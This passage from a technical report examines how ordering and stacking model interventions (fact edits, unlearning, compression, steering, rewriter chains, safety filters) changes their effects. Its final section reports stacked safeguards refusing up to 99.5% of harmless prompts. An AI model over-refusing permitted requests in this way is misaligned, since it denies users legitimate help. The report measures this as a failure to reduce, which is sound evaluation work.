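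This pair also shows why both numbers are needed. The order-free error looks perfect, even though none of the edits work in the wrong order. Subtracting both numbers from 1 gives the score of the worse order.

| Pair | Order-free error on edit success | Order sensitivity on edit success |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT and Wanda | .05 | .24 |
| Fine-tuning and GPTQ | .21 | .36 |
| Fine-tuning and AWQ | .01 | .04 |
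| Fine-tuning and gradient difference | .01 | .67 |
| Fine-tuning and RMU | .00 | .01 |
| LoRA and gradient ascent | .00 | 1.0 |

The better order depended on the specific method, not only on the kind of intervention. Edits usually survived better when pruning came first. GPTQ and AWQ are both forms of quantization, but GPTQ worked better after editing and AWQ worked better before it. The comparison is imperfect because most compression methods required the researchers to decompress the model before editing it and recompress it afterwards.

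MEMIT and Wanda have an order sensitivity of .24 on edit success but .00 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning. A developer who checked only MMLU would miss that the model lost a fifth of its corrected facts in one order.

The .24 gap is fragile. It was .01 when Wanda removed 35% of the weights instead of 25%, and on two other models it was .00 (Mistral 7B Instruct) and .01 (Yi 1.5 9B Chat). Edits followed by pruning also scored .85 at 35% but only .70 at 25%, which is odd because heavier pruning should do more harm. The reported standard error of .03 covers only the variation between batches of edits, so the gap could still be specific to this model at this setting.

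Fine-tuning combined with GPTQ is a more reliable example of order changing edit success while barely changing a benchmark score. At 4 bits per weight, edit success was .79 with editing first and .44 with GPTQ first, while the MMLU scores were .59 and .58. Editing first also gave higher edit success at 3 bits, .27 compared with .10.

None of these interventions is a value module, but fact editing and unlearning come closest, since one serves accuracy and the other harmlessness. How much their order mattered depended heavily on the unlearning method. Gradient difference had order sensitivities of .40 to .67 with the three editors, while RMU had .01 or less. This suggests that a developer who finds a strong order effect between two adapters should try another training method before choosing the better order.

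RMU and MEMIT originally changed different layers of the model, which might have explained their compatibility. So the researchers repeated the test with both methods changing the same layers, and the order sensitivity on edit success was still only .00. The two methods were therefore compatible on this measure without separate layers, though modules that change separate parts of a model may be less likely to interfere.

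### What pairs miss

A third module can change how much the order of the other two matters. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied Wanda, MEMIT and RMU in all six orders to the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B. When they applied only two, swapping the order of MEMIT and either of the others changed edit success by about 5 percentage points. With all three, the best and worst orders were 24 points apart.

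The opposite happened on the base model. MEMIT followed by Wanda scored only 70%, but all six orders of the three interventions scored between 93% and 99.5%. A developer who tested only pairs would have missed a serious problem in the other model and worried about one in the base model that did not appear when all three interventions were applied.

Statisticians have a cheaper way to study full stacks than running every order. In an *order-of-addition experiment*, they add components such as drugs or chemicals in different orders and measure the result. The usual model assumes that the result depends only on which component of each pair comes first:

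expected score = β₀ + the sum of β_jk · z_jk over all pairs

Here z_jk is 1 if component j comes before component k and −1 if after. *Order of Addition in Mixture-Amount Experiments* (2024) gives the example of the order 2, 1, 3, where z₁₂ is −1 and both z₁₃ and z₂₃ are 1. Reversing j and k without changing the order of any other pair changes the expected score by 2β_jk.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not fit this model, but their six scores for the instruction-trained model are enough to do so by least squares:

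| Order | Measured edit success | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, MEMIT, RMU | 99.1% | 100.9% |
| MEMIT, Wanda, RMU | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MEMIT, RMU, Wanda | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| Wanda, RMU, MEMIT | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| RMU, Wanda, MEMIT | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| RMU, MEMIT, Wanda | 74.8% | 76.7% |

Every fitted value is within 2 points of the measured one, although the first exceeds 100%, which is impossible, because the model has no ceiling. The benefit of running MEMIT before RMU is about 14.5 points in the fit, compared with 4.5 points when the researchers tested that pair alone. So pairwise effects can account for most of the 24-point spread if the developer measures them inside the full stack. With only six scores and four fitted numbers, the fit illustrates the model but is not strong evidence for it.

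The order with the best edit success was not the best for safety. The model answered 34.7% of the hazardous questions correctly after Wanda, then MEMIT, then RMU, compared with 31.5% after Wanda, then RMU, then MEMIT, and 26.3% after the order that kept the fewest edits.

For five modules, the pairwise model has 11 unknowns, one for the average and one for each of the ten pairs. *Exact optimality and foldover designs in order-of-addition experiments* (Georgiou, Evangelaras and Stylianou, 2026) discusses designs that estimate all 11 from 12 well-chosen orders. These orders keep the same balance between pairs as the full set of 120, so each run is as informative as it would be in the full set. Randomly chosen orders generally lack this balance.

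Twelve runs leave only one to spare for estimating error. Georgiou and colleagues proved that adding any one order to such a design gives the best possible design of the new size, by several standard criteria. A developer can therefore add the order already in use without making the experiment less efficient. The developer can also run the 12 orders of a suitable design and their reverses, 24 in all. This prevents one kind of bias, which arises when the effect of one pair's order depends on another pair's order.

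For five modules, the 26 small stacks and 12 full orders come to 38 stacks. The small stacks show which modules interfere, and the full orders show how much order matters when all five modules run. The pairwise model can still miss some effects, such as harm that a module causes only when it runs immediately after another.

### Side effects on 67 behaviours

A module may also damage values that no other module in the stack protects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for such damage by steering three open-weight models toward one behaviour at a time and measuring the effect on 67 behaviours, including concision, empathy and refusal. The result for each model is a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour.

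To compute an entry, the researchers found the range of steering strengths at which the model still wrote normal text. They picked five strengths in that range and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. They used six kinds of prompts, from coding problems to borderline harmful requests, so that each behaviour had a chance to appear. Another language model, the judge, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4.

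For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores for one behaviour against the steering strength. The matrix entry is the average of the 96 slopes. Multiplying it by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in score. For example, if the strengths run from −0.05 to 0.05 and the average slope is 2.5 points per unit, the total change is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 points. A whole matrix took about 128,000 answers.

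To separate side effects from noise, Ong and colleagues checked whether the slopes agreed across prompts. They divided each entry by its standard error (the standard deviation of the slopes divided by √96), applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit on false discoveries, and treated entries that failed as zero. They also steered in random directions, which moved scores by only about 0.007 points, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 points for the typical significant side effect. The random test was small, but the effects also ranked similarly in matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

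Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were significant, or 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. Many were asymmetric. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Testing module A's effect on module B's value therefore can't replace testing B's effect on A's. This asymmetry isn't order dependence, because only one vector was active at a time.

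The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the first's on the answers both scored. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge reached the team's threshold of 0.70 on only four. A developer should check an automated judge against human ratings for each value before trusting small differences.

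Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects from ordinary text, without steering the model. They trained a linear map W to predict a later layer's activations from those at the layer where the steering vector enters. For each behaviour, they also trained a *probe*, a direction r in the later layer's activations that tracks the judge's score. The forecast for steering with vector v is the dot product of Wv and r. A positive value predicts that the behaviour will increase.

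The forecasts were only moderately accurate. Their ranking of side effects had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, and measurement noise limited the possible correlation to at most 0.79 to 0.91. The simpler check in common use, which compares the steering vectors' directions, had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.28. Among the tenth of effects that the new method predicted to be largest, it got the direction of the effect right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The simpler check was right 66% to 75% of the time, too close to the new method to tell them apart.

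The same top tenth of predictions contained only 18% to 23% of the effects that were actually large. A developer could use these predictions to decide what to test first, but a low prediction doesn't justify skipping a test.

### Thousands of edits in different orders

With thousands of changes to one model, even testing every pair is impractical. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead tested a few orders likely to cause trouble. For each of 4,000 factual edits to Llama-3 8B, they measured how large a change it would make to the unedited model. They then applied the edits in their usual order, from smallest to largest, and from largest to smallest. These were again factual edits, not value modules, but a team that repeatedly patches a model could face the same problem.

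The editing methods store each fact in a weight matrix W. An internal pattern k identifies the subject of the fact, and the edit changes the matrix's output for k from v_old to v_new. In the simplest version of such a method, the size of the matrix after edit n is

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where ‖·‖ denotes size. Liu and colleagues found that larger matrices led to larger new outputs, which enlarged the matrix further. This loop made the weights grow roughly exponentially until the model failed. Large edits probably start the loop sooner, which would explain why applying them first was so harmful.

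Their remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, breaks the loop by rescaling every new output to a fixed size τ, which they measured on the unedited model:

v_new ← τ · v_new / ‖v_new‖

They tested it with AlphaEdit, an editing method designed to protect existing knowledge. The score, out of 100, combines success on the edited facts, success on reworded questions, and preservation of related facts.

| AlphaEdit | Usual order | Smallest first | Largest first | Spread |
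|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 edits | 81.76 | 82.77 | 54.70 | 28.07 |
| 1,500 edits, rescaled | 86.25 | 84.91 | 87.68 | 2.77 |
| 4,000 edits | 52.85 | 50.32 | 50.76 | 2.53 |
| 4,000 edits, rescaled | 83.44 | 82.01 | 83.76 | 1.75 |

At 1,500 edits, rescaling cut the spread in scores between orders from 28.07 to 2.77 points and raised the score in every order. At 4,000 edits, the spread without rescaling was only 2.53 points, but the model had failed in all three orders. Developers should therefore always report scores alongside order sensitivity, because a stack that fails in every order also shows almost no order sensitivity.

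The results also depend on how many edits precede the measurement. With MEMIT, rescaling reduced the spread after 300 edits from 34.35 to 0.38 points, but after 1,000 edits it had risen to 11.73 points, and the largest-first order was again the worst.

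## Running text rewriters one after another

In a chain of text rewriters, each one edits the previous one's output, and the user sees only the last version. A rewriter built on a language model usually writes the whole answer out again, so it can change sentences that had nothing wrong with them, including ones an earlier rewriter just corrected.

Suppose the hospital's fact checker looks up a painkiller and adds "or 2,000 mg if you have liver disease" to a sentence about the maximum daily dose. The tone rewriter then receives the new sentence without the database entry behind it, and its only instruction is to make the answer friendly and easy to read. It could follow that instruction by shortening the sentence to "Just stay within the daily limit", which would erase the correction.

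Repeated revision predates these chains. In Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafted an answer to a harmful request, criticised the draft against a written principle and rewrote it, then did the same with further principles. Anthropic drew the principles at random and used the revised answers as training data, so nobody had to choose an order for a live system. Aligner, the small rewriter described earlier, corrects answers while the chatbot is in use, but it uses only one module. Developers have to consider order once they give each value its own rewriter.

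### Three rewriters on the same conversations

Jeong and colleagues tested such a chain directly with MARA, a system they built from a fact rewriter, a persona rewriter and a coherence rewriter. They compared different arrangements of the rewriters on FoCus, a set of conversations about landmarks in which a good answer uses both a fact from Wikipedia and the user's stated interests. The sample had 100 conversations with 563 questions. In one conversation, a user who likes lakes asks whether there is a lake near Chaos Crags, a group of lava domes in California.

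Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, drafted each answer. Every rewriter then received the question, the original draft and the previous rewriter's version. The persona rewriter also received the user's profile, and the other two received keywords for the topic. The fact rewriter had no source passage to check against and had to rely on what the model had learned in training. The instructions for the fact and coherence rewriters did not include preserving changes made for other purposes.

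GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. Groundedness measures whether an answer correctly uses the reference fact, which the scoring model could see.

| Arrangement | Coherence (1–3) | Groundedness (0–1) | Naturalness (1–3) | Engagingness (1–3) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 2.39 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 1.0 |
| Facts, coherence, persona | 2.54 | 0.56 | 1.99 | 2.85 | 4.0 |
| Coherence, persona, facts | 2.65 | 0.60 | 2.15 | 2.66 | 4.0 |
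| Persona, facts, coherence | 2.56 | 0.59 | 1.96 | 2.68 | 4.0 |
| All three in parallel, then a finalizer | 2.57 | 0.59 | 1.93 | 2.75 | 5.0 |
| A planner chooses the rewriters and their order | 2.67 | 0.65 | 2.15 | 2.83 | 4.4 |

Among the fixed orders, groundedness was highest with the fact rewriter last, and engagingness was highest with the persona rewriter last. Coherence didn't follow this pattern. It was 2.56 with the coherence rewriter last and 2.65 with that rewriter first.

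Comparing each rewriter alone with sequences of all three shows where interference occurred. The fact rewriter alone reached a groundedness of 0.61. Running the coherence and persona rewriters after it lowered this to 0.56, while running them before it gave 0.60. The persona rewriter alone reached an engagingness of 2.77, which fell to 2.68 when the other two followed. Even on its own, the coherence rewriter had the side effect of lowering naturalness from 2.02 to 1.89.

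### How much of this is order?

Jeong and colleagues wrote that performance varied significantly with the order, but they gave no error bars or significance test for this comparison. Their scores for the unrefined drafts varied by ±0.01 to ±0.02 over three runs. If the chains were equally stable, the gap of 0.19 in engagingness is probably real, the gap of 0.04 in groundedness is borderline, and the difference of 0.01 between the last two orders could be noise.

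The three orders are also rotations of one another. The fact rewriter ran last only once, after coherence and then persona. Its good result might have come from running last, from running after the persona rewriter, or from the coherence rewriter running first. The pairwise model described earlier has four unknowns for three modules, so three orders are too few to fit it. Testing the order persona, coherence, facts would have been a useful start.

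Another problem is that the fact rewriter ran on a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last rewriter produces the final wording, so putting the best writer there could improve coherence and naturalness whatever its task. The size of the effect fits this explanation. When Jeong and colleagues gave the fact rewriter in the planner version the older model, coherence fell by 0.11 and naturalness by 0.15. The order with facts last beat the other two orders by similar amounts, 0.09 to 0.11 on coherence and 0.16 to 0.19 on naturalness.

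The scores also depend on an automatic judge. Eight people rated answers to 288 of the questions, and their rankings correlated with the judge's at 0.58 for engagingness, 0.48 for groundedness and only 0.35 for naturalness. They preferred the planner version to the unrefined drafts, rating them 82.9 and 65.5 out of 100 overall, but they did not compare different orders of the rewriters.

Later rewriters can weaken the changes made by an earlier one, and engagingness seems to drop when the persona rewriter runs early. The results don't establish a best order for these three rewriters or for others.

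### A planner that reads only the draft

The planner is a language model that reads the question and the draft, then decides which rewriters to run and in what order. It scored best for coherence and groundedness, and nearly best for engagingness. Its weakness is that it makes the whole plan before any rewriting happens.

In one of Jeong and colleagues' examples, the user received several factual claims that no fact rewriter had checked. The user had asked what a building was, and the draft answered only that it needed more context. The planner chose the coherence rewriter and then the persona rewriter, leaving out the fact rewriter because the draft contained no facts to verify. The coherence rewriter then identified the building as the Galusha House, a historic house in Vermont, and the persona rewriter added that it had ties to the Underground Railroad. A developer could prevent unchecked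 claims like these by waiting until the other rewriters have finished before deciding whether to check facts.

The evidence that the planner chooses well is also limited. On 20 conversations, its choices scored 0.58 for groundedness, compared with 0.47 for rewriters chosen at random. But the planner version averaged 4.4 model calls and the random version 2.0, so some of the advantage may come from running more rewriters.

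On the same 20 conversations, Jeong and colleagues tried every sequence for each question and kept the best-scoring answer. This "ideal planner", as they called it, reached a groundedness of 0.80. They did not specify which score they used to choose the best answer, but if it came from the same judge, part of the gain is luck. Three rewriters can be run in 15 different sequences of one, two or three. If all 15 answers were equally good and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would still average about 1.7 standard deviations above the true quality. So 0.80 is better treated as an optimistic ceiling than as a target for a planner, which has to choose a sequence before it sees any scores.

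### One rewriter for everything

A developer can avoid the ordering problem by giving one rewriter all three tasks. Jeong and colleagues also tested this, including running the combined rewriter repeatedly. Their overall score is the average of the four measures, each rescaled to 0–100. This report uses the same formula to calculate the score for the planner with one model throughout.

| Arrangement | Groundedness | Engagingness | Overall |
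|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.49 | 2.15 | 56.8 |
| Fact rewriter only | 0.61 | 2.52 | 68.8 |
| Persona rewriter only | 0.49 | 2.77 | 68.4 |
| Coherence rewriter only | 0.53 | 2.57 | 62.3 |
| One combined rewriter | 0.58 | 2.55 | 67.5 |
| The combined rewriter, repeated | 0.50 | 2.39 | 61.2 |
| Planner, older model throughout | 0.57 | 2.80 | 68.8 |
| Planner, stronger model for facts | 0.65 | 2.83 | 74.4 |

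The planner version beat the combined rewriter by 6.9 points. With the older model in every role, its lead shrank to 1.3 points. If the combined rewriter also used the older model, which seems likely, most of the 6.9-point lead came from the better fact model rather than from dividing the work. Specialised rewriters still gave more engaging answers, but the combined rewriter needs only one call after the draft.

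By the same formula, the three fixed orders scored between 67.3 and 70.8. The fact rewriter alone scored 68.8, so the worst chain did slightly worse than one of the rewriters in it. The overall average doesn't show what the chain gained in engagingness, but a developer who adds two rewriters should at least check that the chain scores higher than a single rewriter.

Repeating the combined rewriter removed most of its gain in groundedness. Jeong and colleagues suggest that repetition amplifies early errors. Human ratings of groundedness also fell with Self-Refine, an older method in which one model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, from 0.57 for the unrefined drafts to 0.36 after refinement.

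### Drift over many rewrites

Small changes can add up when a system repeatedly rewrites its own output. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed each of 20 texts through 50 rewrites, each starting from the previous version. They used six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

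To measure drift, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property after 50 rewrites from its starting value:

final value = I + s · starting value

If the slope s is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly converges to I / (1 − s), which they called an *attractor*. The strength of the pull toward it is 1 − s. For example, if the fitted line for length is 600 + 0.25 · starting length, the attractor is 600 / 0.75 = 800 characters. One rewrite shortens a text of 1,600 characters to 1,000 and lengthens one of 400 to 700, which reduces the difference between them from 1,200 characters to 300.

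The text drifted least when the instruction was to rephrase and most when it was to continue. This suggests that a narrow instruction such as "correct the dose and change nothing else" should cause less drift than "improve this answer", although even rephrasing caused some drift. Toxicity quickly fell to near zero, while length rose with some models and fell with others.

Testing only one rewrite can also lead to choosing the wrong model. When told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B after one rewrite, but after nine rewrites Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. Most chains of value modules are far shorter than 50 steps, so long-run behaviour matters more for a chatbot that keeps reusing and rewriting its earlier answers.

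Later work shows that repeated revision can also help if each pass has a specific fault to repair. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic model to compare a Chinese sentence with an attempted grammar correction, point out missed errors and needless changes, and explain how to fix them. The model that made the correction then revises it.

The improvement came from the detail in the criticism. The score, from 0 to 100, combines *precision*, the share of edits that were right, with *recall*, the share of needed edits that the model made, and gives precision more weight. Qwen3-8B scored 19.0 without revision and 46.4 after one round of detailed criticism. It scored 18.5 when the critic's only message for a faulty attempt was that it was incorrect and the model should try again. With criticism from an ordinary, untrained Qwen3-8B, it scored 15.9.

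Further rounds helped weaker models most. Qwen2.5's score rose from 39.0 after one round to 46.3 after six, while a Qwen3 model already trained on grammar correction gained about two points from the first round and nothing consistent after that. The process did not always settle. In one sentence, the critic kept proposing to switch between "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for", although both were acceptable. Chang and colleagues suggest keeping track of earlier revisions to prevent such cycles.

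### Small edits that reverse the meaning

One way to protect earlier edits is to let each rewriter change only the words it has a reason to change. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) tested this on rude and hateful texts. In one condition, Qwen2.5-7B received a list of the harmful words and an instruction to rewrite only those. In the other, it could rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared the two results for each of 60 texts without knowing which was which.

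One text criticised a "dumb comment" and told its writer to think before speaking. The local edit only replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful", so the result was polite but praised the comment it was supposed to criticise. The full rewrite kept the original point by advising the person to consider their words more carefully, and it won by 26 votes to 4.

The same fault would be serious in a hospital. If a tone rewriter flags "dangerous" in "It is dangerous to stop this drug suddenly" and replaces it with "fine", the one-word change removes the warning, and a fact checker that ran earlier can't catch it.

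People preferred the full rewrite for 39 texts and the local edit for 15, with no clear winner for six. The full rewrite's lead came from the 30 texts that Park classed as mild, where people preferred it 26 to 1. For the 30 classed as strong, preferences were almost evenly split, with 14 for the local edit and 13 for the full rewrite. These classes were rough and nobody checked them independently, so they are a poor basis for choosing a method automatically.

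Local edits often left the insult in place. For example, the model removed a swear word but kept "You're a waste of space". Full rewrites sometimes changed too much, such as by turning an accusation that someone was a liar and a fraud into a suggestion that there might have been a misunderstanding.

Automatic scores cannot show which failure is worse, because the result depends on how they are weighted. On the 30 texts from a public dataset, local edits were more similar to the originals (0.911, against 0.862 for full rewrites), while full rewrites removed more toxicity. Park combined the two measures with different weights, and local edits won 87% of comparisons when only similarity counted but 23% when only toxicity did. A developer should therefore check separately whether the harm is gone and whether each claim, warning and criticism still means the same.

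### Giving later rewriters the evidence

The tone rewriter in the opening example would have been more likely to keep the liver warning if it had received the database entry. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a rewriter that had this kind of evidence. They studied AI agents that carry out long research and business tasks and then report back. The agents often used file names and labels that the person who requested the work had never seen.

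The rewriter, DeepSeek V4 Pro, received the request, the agent's reply and the full record of the agent's work. It had to answer the latest message first, state what the agent had done and found, show where to check the evidence, and define every unfamiliar name. A reply failed if the reader couldn't interpret it, it was in the wrong language or it didn't answer the request. The researchers compared rewriting with giving instructions to the agent itself at the same 256 points.

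| How the reply was written | Failed replies | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's usual reply | 52% | 1.41 |
| Agent told that the reader has not seen its work | 50% | 1.34 |
| Agent given the specific requirements | 43% | 1.07 |
| Usual reply rewritten with the record and the requirements | 36% | 1.13 |

The rewriter made the replies both clearer and more accurate, so improving one value did not have to worsen the other. Five human readers confirmed the gain in clarity. They judged versions from 83 of these points without knowing which were rewrites, and they failed 52% of the originals and 32% of the rewrites.

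In the first three rows, a general notice about the reader had little effect, while specific requirements helped. For a chain of value modules, this suggests replacing "preserve the facts" with an exact list, such as "keep the 2,000 mg limit and the condition that it applies to people with liver disease". Jiang and colleagues did not report a rewriter that worked without the record, so the experiment doesn't show how much the record contributed.

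MARA provides weaker evidence that rewriters work better when given information about one another. In the planner version, each rewriter received the planned order and the reasons for it. When Jeong and colleagues withheld this information, groundedness fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and engagingness from 2.83 to 2.75.

Sharing evidence creates a new privacy risk. If a redactor removes a patient's name from the answer but not from the record, a later rewriter that can read the record can put the name back. The developer must redact the record as well, or run the redactor again at the end.

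### Keeping edits attached to the right words

Some rewriters return a list of edits instead of a new text. Suppose a fact checker and a tone module both read the same draft. One edit from the fact checker replaces characters 210 to 214 with the correct dose, and one from the tone module adds a 20-character greeting at the start. If the system applies the greeting first, the dose moves 20 characters later, and the correction overwrites other text.

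Lou and Akef (2026), in *STAGEET*, avoid this problem in a system that corrects Arabic grammar. Its four stages correct word spacing, then spelling, then word forms and word choice, and finally punctuation. Each stage bases its edits on the previous stage's output, so every edit refers to words that are still there.

They chose the order for the same reason. Spacing edits can split or merge words, and an edit planned for a word that no longer exists has lost its *anchor*, the place in the text where it belongs. Punctuation comes last because people often disagree about it, and so that it doesn't interfere with word choice. By the same reasoning, a developer of a value stack would run modules that restructure the answer before modules that adjust single words or numbers.

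The approach works, but Lou and Akef tested only this order, so the evidence doesn't show that it is the best one. On one set of Arabic texts, their better version scored 80.1, compared with 79.6 for the best earlier system they reported. On another set, it scored 81.9, and the best earlier system scored 83.1.

A fixed order also causes a problem in training. Lou and Akef trained each stage on sentences in which the earlier stages had made exactly the right corrections. In use, a stage also receives the earlier stages' mistakes, which it has not learned to handle. A developer could train a rewriter on the real output of the one before it, but would then have to retrain it if the order changed.

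Well-matched rewriters can build on each other's work. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) used two rewriters in sequence to improve Python programs for training a language model. The first improved the style, and the second made each program complete and efficient. The first raised the trained model's scores on two coding tests by at least 7 points, and adding the second raised them by at least 5 more. These scores measure how useful the programs were for training, so they don't show whether the second rewriter preserved all the first one's style changes.

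### Keeping only the edits that most revisions share

A single rewrite may contain an edit that the same model would not make on another try. Chang and colleagues filter out such edits by voting. Their critic produces several independent criticisms of the same attempt, and the second model writes one revision from each. A program breaks every revision into insertions, deletions and replacements, and keeps only those that appear in more than half of the revisions.

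With four revisions, an edit needs three votes. For Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 47.6% with a single revision to 54.8%, while recall fell from 42.2% to 40.0%. Voting therefore suits values for which a wrong edit does more harm than a missed one.

It also uses more *tokens*, the word fragments that a model generates. Revising in sequence for up to four rounds gave Qwen3-8B a score of 50.8 and used an average of 144 tokens. Voting on four revisions scored 51.0 but used 294 tokens. Combining the two methods scored 53.6 and used 446.

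All of Chang and colleagues' revisions had the same aim, and the vote depends on that. If a developer instead ran a fact rewriter, a tone rewriter and a privacy rewriter in parallel and kept only the edits that at least two of them made, the vote would discard useful edits. Only the fact rewriter is likely to correct a dose, and only the privacy rewriter is likely to remove a name, so both edits would be lost. To avoid this, a developer can take the vote among several revisions from one module, then pass the result to the next module.

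A majority vote keeps two edits only if they occur together in at least one revision. With four revisions and three votes needed to keep an edit, any two kept edits occur together in at least two revisions. But the vote can still keep one edit and drop another that belongs with it. Suppose all four revisions move the warning "Do not take this with alcohol" from the middle of an answer, two to the beginning and two to the end. The deletion from the middle gets four votes, but each insertion gets only two, so the final answer omits a warning that all four revisions kept.

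## Stacking filters and setting the run order in deployed products

When any filter in a stack can block an answer, the user gets the answer only if every filter passes it. The order of the filters therefore doesn't change which answers get through, as long as they all read the same text.

Order still affects cost and delay. Suppose a keyword filter takes 5 milliseconds and blocks 1% of answers, while a *judge*, a language model that classifies each answer, takes 400 milliseconds and blocks 4%. If the system stops at the first block, checking takes an average of 401 milliseconds with the keyword filter first (5 + 0.99 × 400) and 404.8 milliseconds with the judge first (400 + 0.96 × 5).

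Let c be a filter's cost and b the share of answers it blocks. Running filter 1 first is cheaper when

c₁ + (1 − b₁)c₂ < c₂ + (1 − b₂)c₁

which simplifies to c₁/b₁ < c₂/b₂. The filter with the lowest cost per block should therefore go first. The saving is under 4 milliseconds here because nearly every answer passes the first filter and goes on to the second anyway.

Running slow filters at the same time usually saves more time. Two judges that take 400 and 300 milliseconds need 700 in sequence but 400 in parallel, though the developer then pays for both judges on every answer. NVIDIA also offers an experimental setting that lets the model start writing the answer while filters are still checking the question. If 2% of questions are unsafe, the system throws away the text it wrote for those, and answers to the other 98% arrive sooner. The answer still has to pass the output checks before anyone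 sees it.

Run order can also distort a developer's records. When a system stops at the first block, a filter near the end never receives the answers that earlier filters blocked, so it logs fewer blocks than it would if it ran alone. The developer may then remove a good filter because it seldom blocks anything.

### How false alarms add up

Let pᵢ be the probability that filter i blocks a harmless answer. If the filters make their mistakes independently, a harmless answer passes all of them with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The stack's false-alarm rate is therefore

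1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means the product over all the filters. Five filters that each block 2% of harmless answers together block 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of them. To bring the stack's rate down to 2%, the developer would need filters with a rate of about 0.4% each. The problem grows over a conversation. If false alarms also occur independently from one answer to the next, a user who should receive 20 harmless answers has an 87% chance of losing at least one.

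Filters often block the same harmless answers, which lowers the total blocked. If each of the five filters blocks 2% of harmless answers, the stack blocks only 2% when they all block the same ones and 10% when no two overlap. The 9.6% from the formula is therefore close to the worst case.

For two filters, the chance that both block a harmless answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Two filters with a 2% rate and a correlation of 0.5 both block 1.02% of harmless answers. At least one of them blocks 2% + 2% − 1.02% = 2.98%, compared with 3.96% if they were independent.

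The same overlap lets through more harmful answers, which reach the user only when every filter misses them. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers and their misses are independent, 1% will get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises this to 5.5%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that similar judges built on language models tend to miss the same cases. A second judge much like the first may therefore add few false alarms but also little protection.

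A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking an answer only when at least two filters flag it. With five independent filters that each have a 2% false-alarm rate, this lowers the stack's rate from 9.6% to about 0.4%. The order of the filters still doesn't matter, because the system only counts flags. But the rule makes sense only for filters that check the same value. If only the privacy filter can recognise a patient's name, no other filter will flag it, and the system won't block the answer.

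### Over-refusal in an assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared single safeguards with a stack of seven on harmless prompts. The safeguarded model was Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. One set had 100 harmless counterparts to harmful requests, and the other had 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal. The researchers counted a prompt as refused if either a filter blocked it or the model declined to answer.

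Five of the safeguards were filters. Two used surface statistics of the text, one was a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, and two were probes that read Vicuna's activations. The other two safeguards changed how the model answered. One added an instruction that made the model more likely to refuse. The other, the *aggregator*, sent the model several slightly misspelled copies of the prompt and returned an answer that matched the majority response.

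| Safeguard or stack | Refused, 100 matched prompts | Refused, 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| Either surface filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Added instruction | 39% | 86% |
| Refused with at least one safeguard running alone | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
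| All seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

The stack refused 23 of the 100 matched prompts that the model had answered with each safeguard running alone. Seven pure filters could not produce this result, because a stack of filters blocks only what at least one of them blocks. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals mainly to the two safeguards that change how the model answers. A model told to be wary may refuse a misspelled prompt it would otherwise answer. Running only those two together would test this explanation. The researchers also suggest that the probes read activations the other safeguards had altered, but this is hard to reconcile with their run order, where the probes check the original prompt first.

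The 81% prediction is too high to be a fair baseline. Each safeguard's refusal rate includes prompts that the model refuses by itself, so the calculation counts those refusals seven times. If we count the model's own 8% once and treat only the additional refusals as independent, the prediction falls to about 68%. Measured against that baseline, overlap between the safeguards lowers the refusal rate by about 8 points instead of 21.

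Removing the guard model barely reduced over-refusal. The guard model refused 26% of the matched prompts when it ran alone, but the stack without it still refused 82%. To find out which module causes a stack's over-refusal, a developer has to remove modules from the full stack one at a time, because the refusal rates of modules run alone can point to the wrong one.

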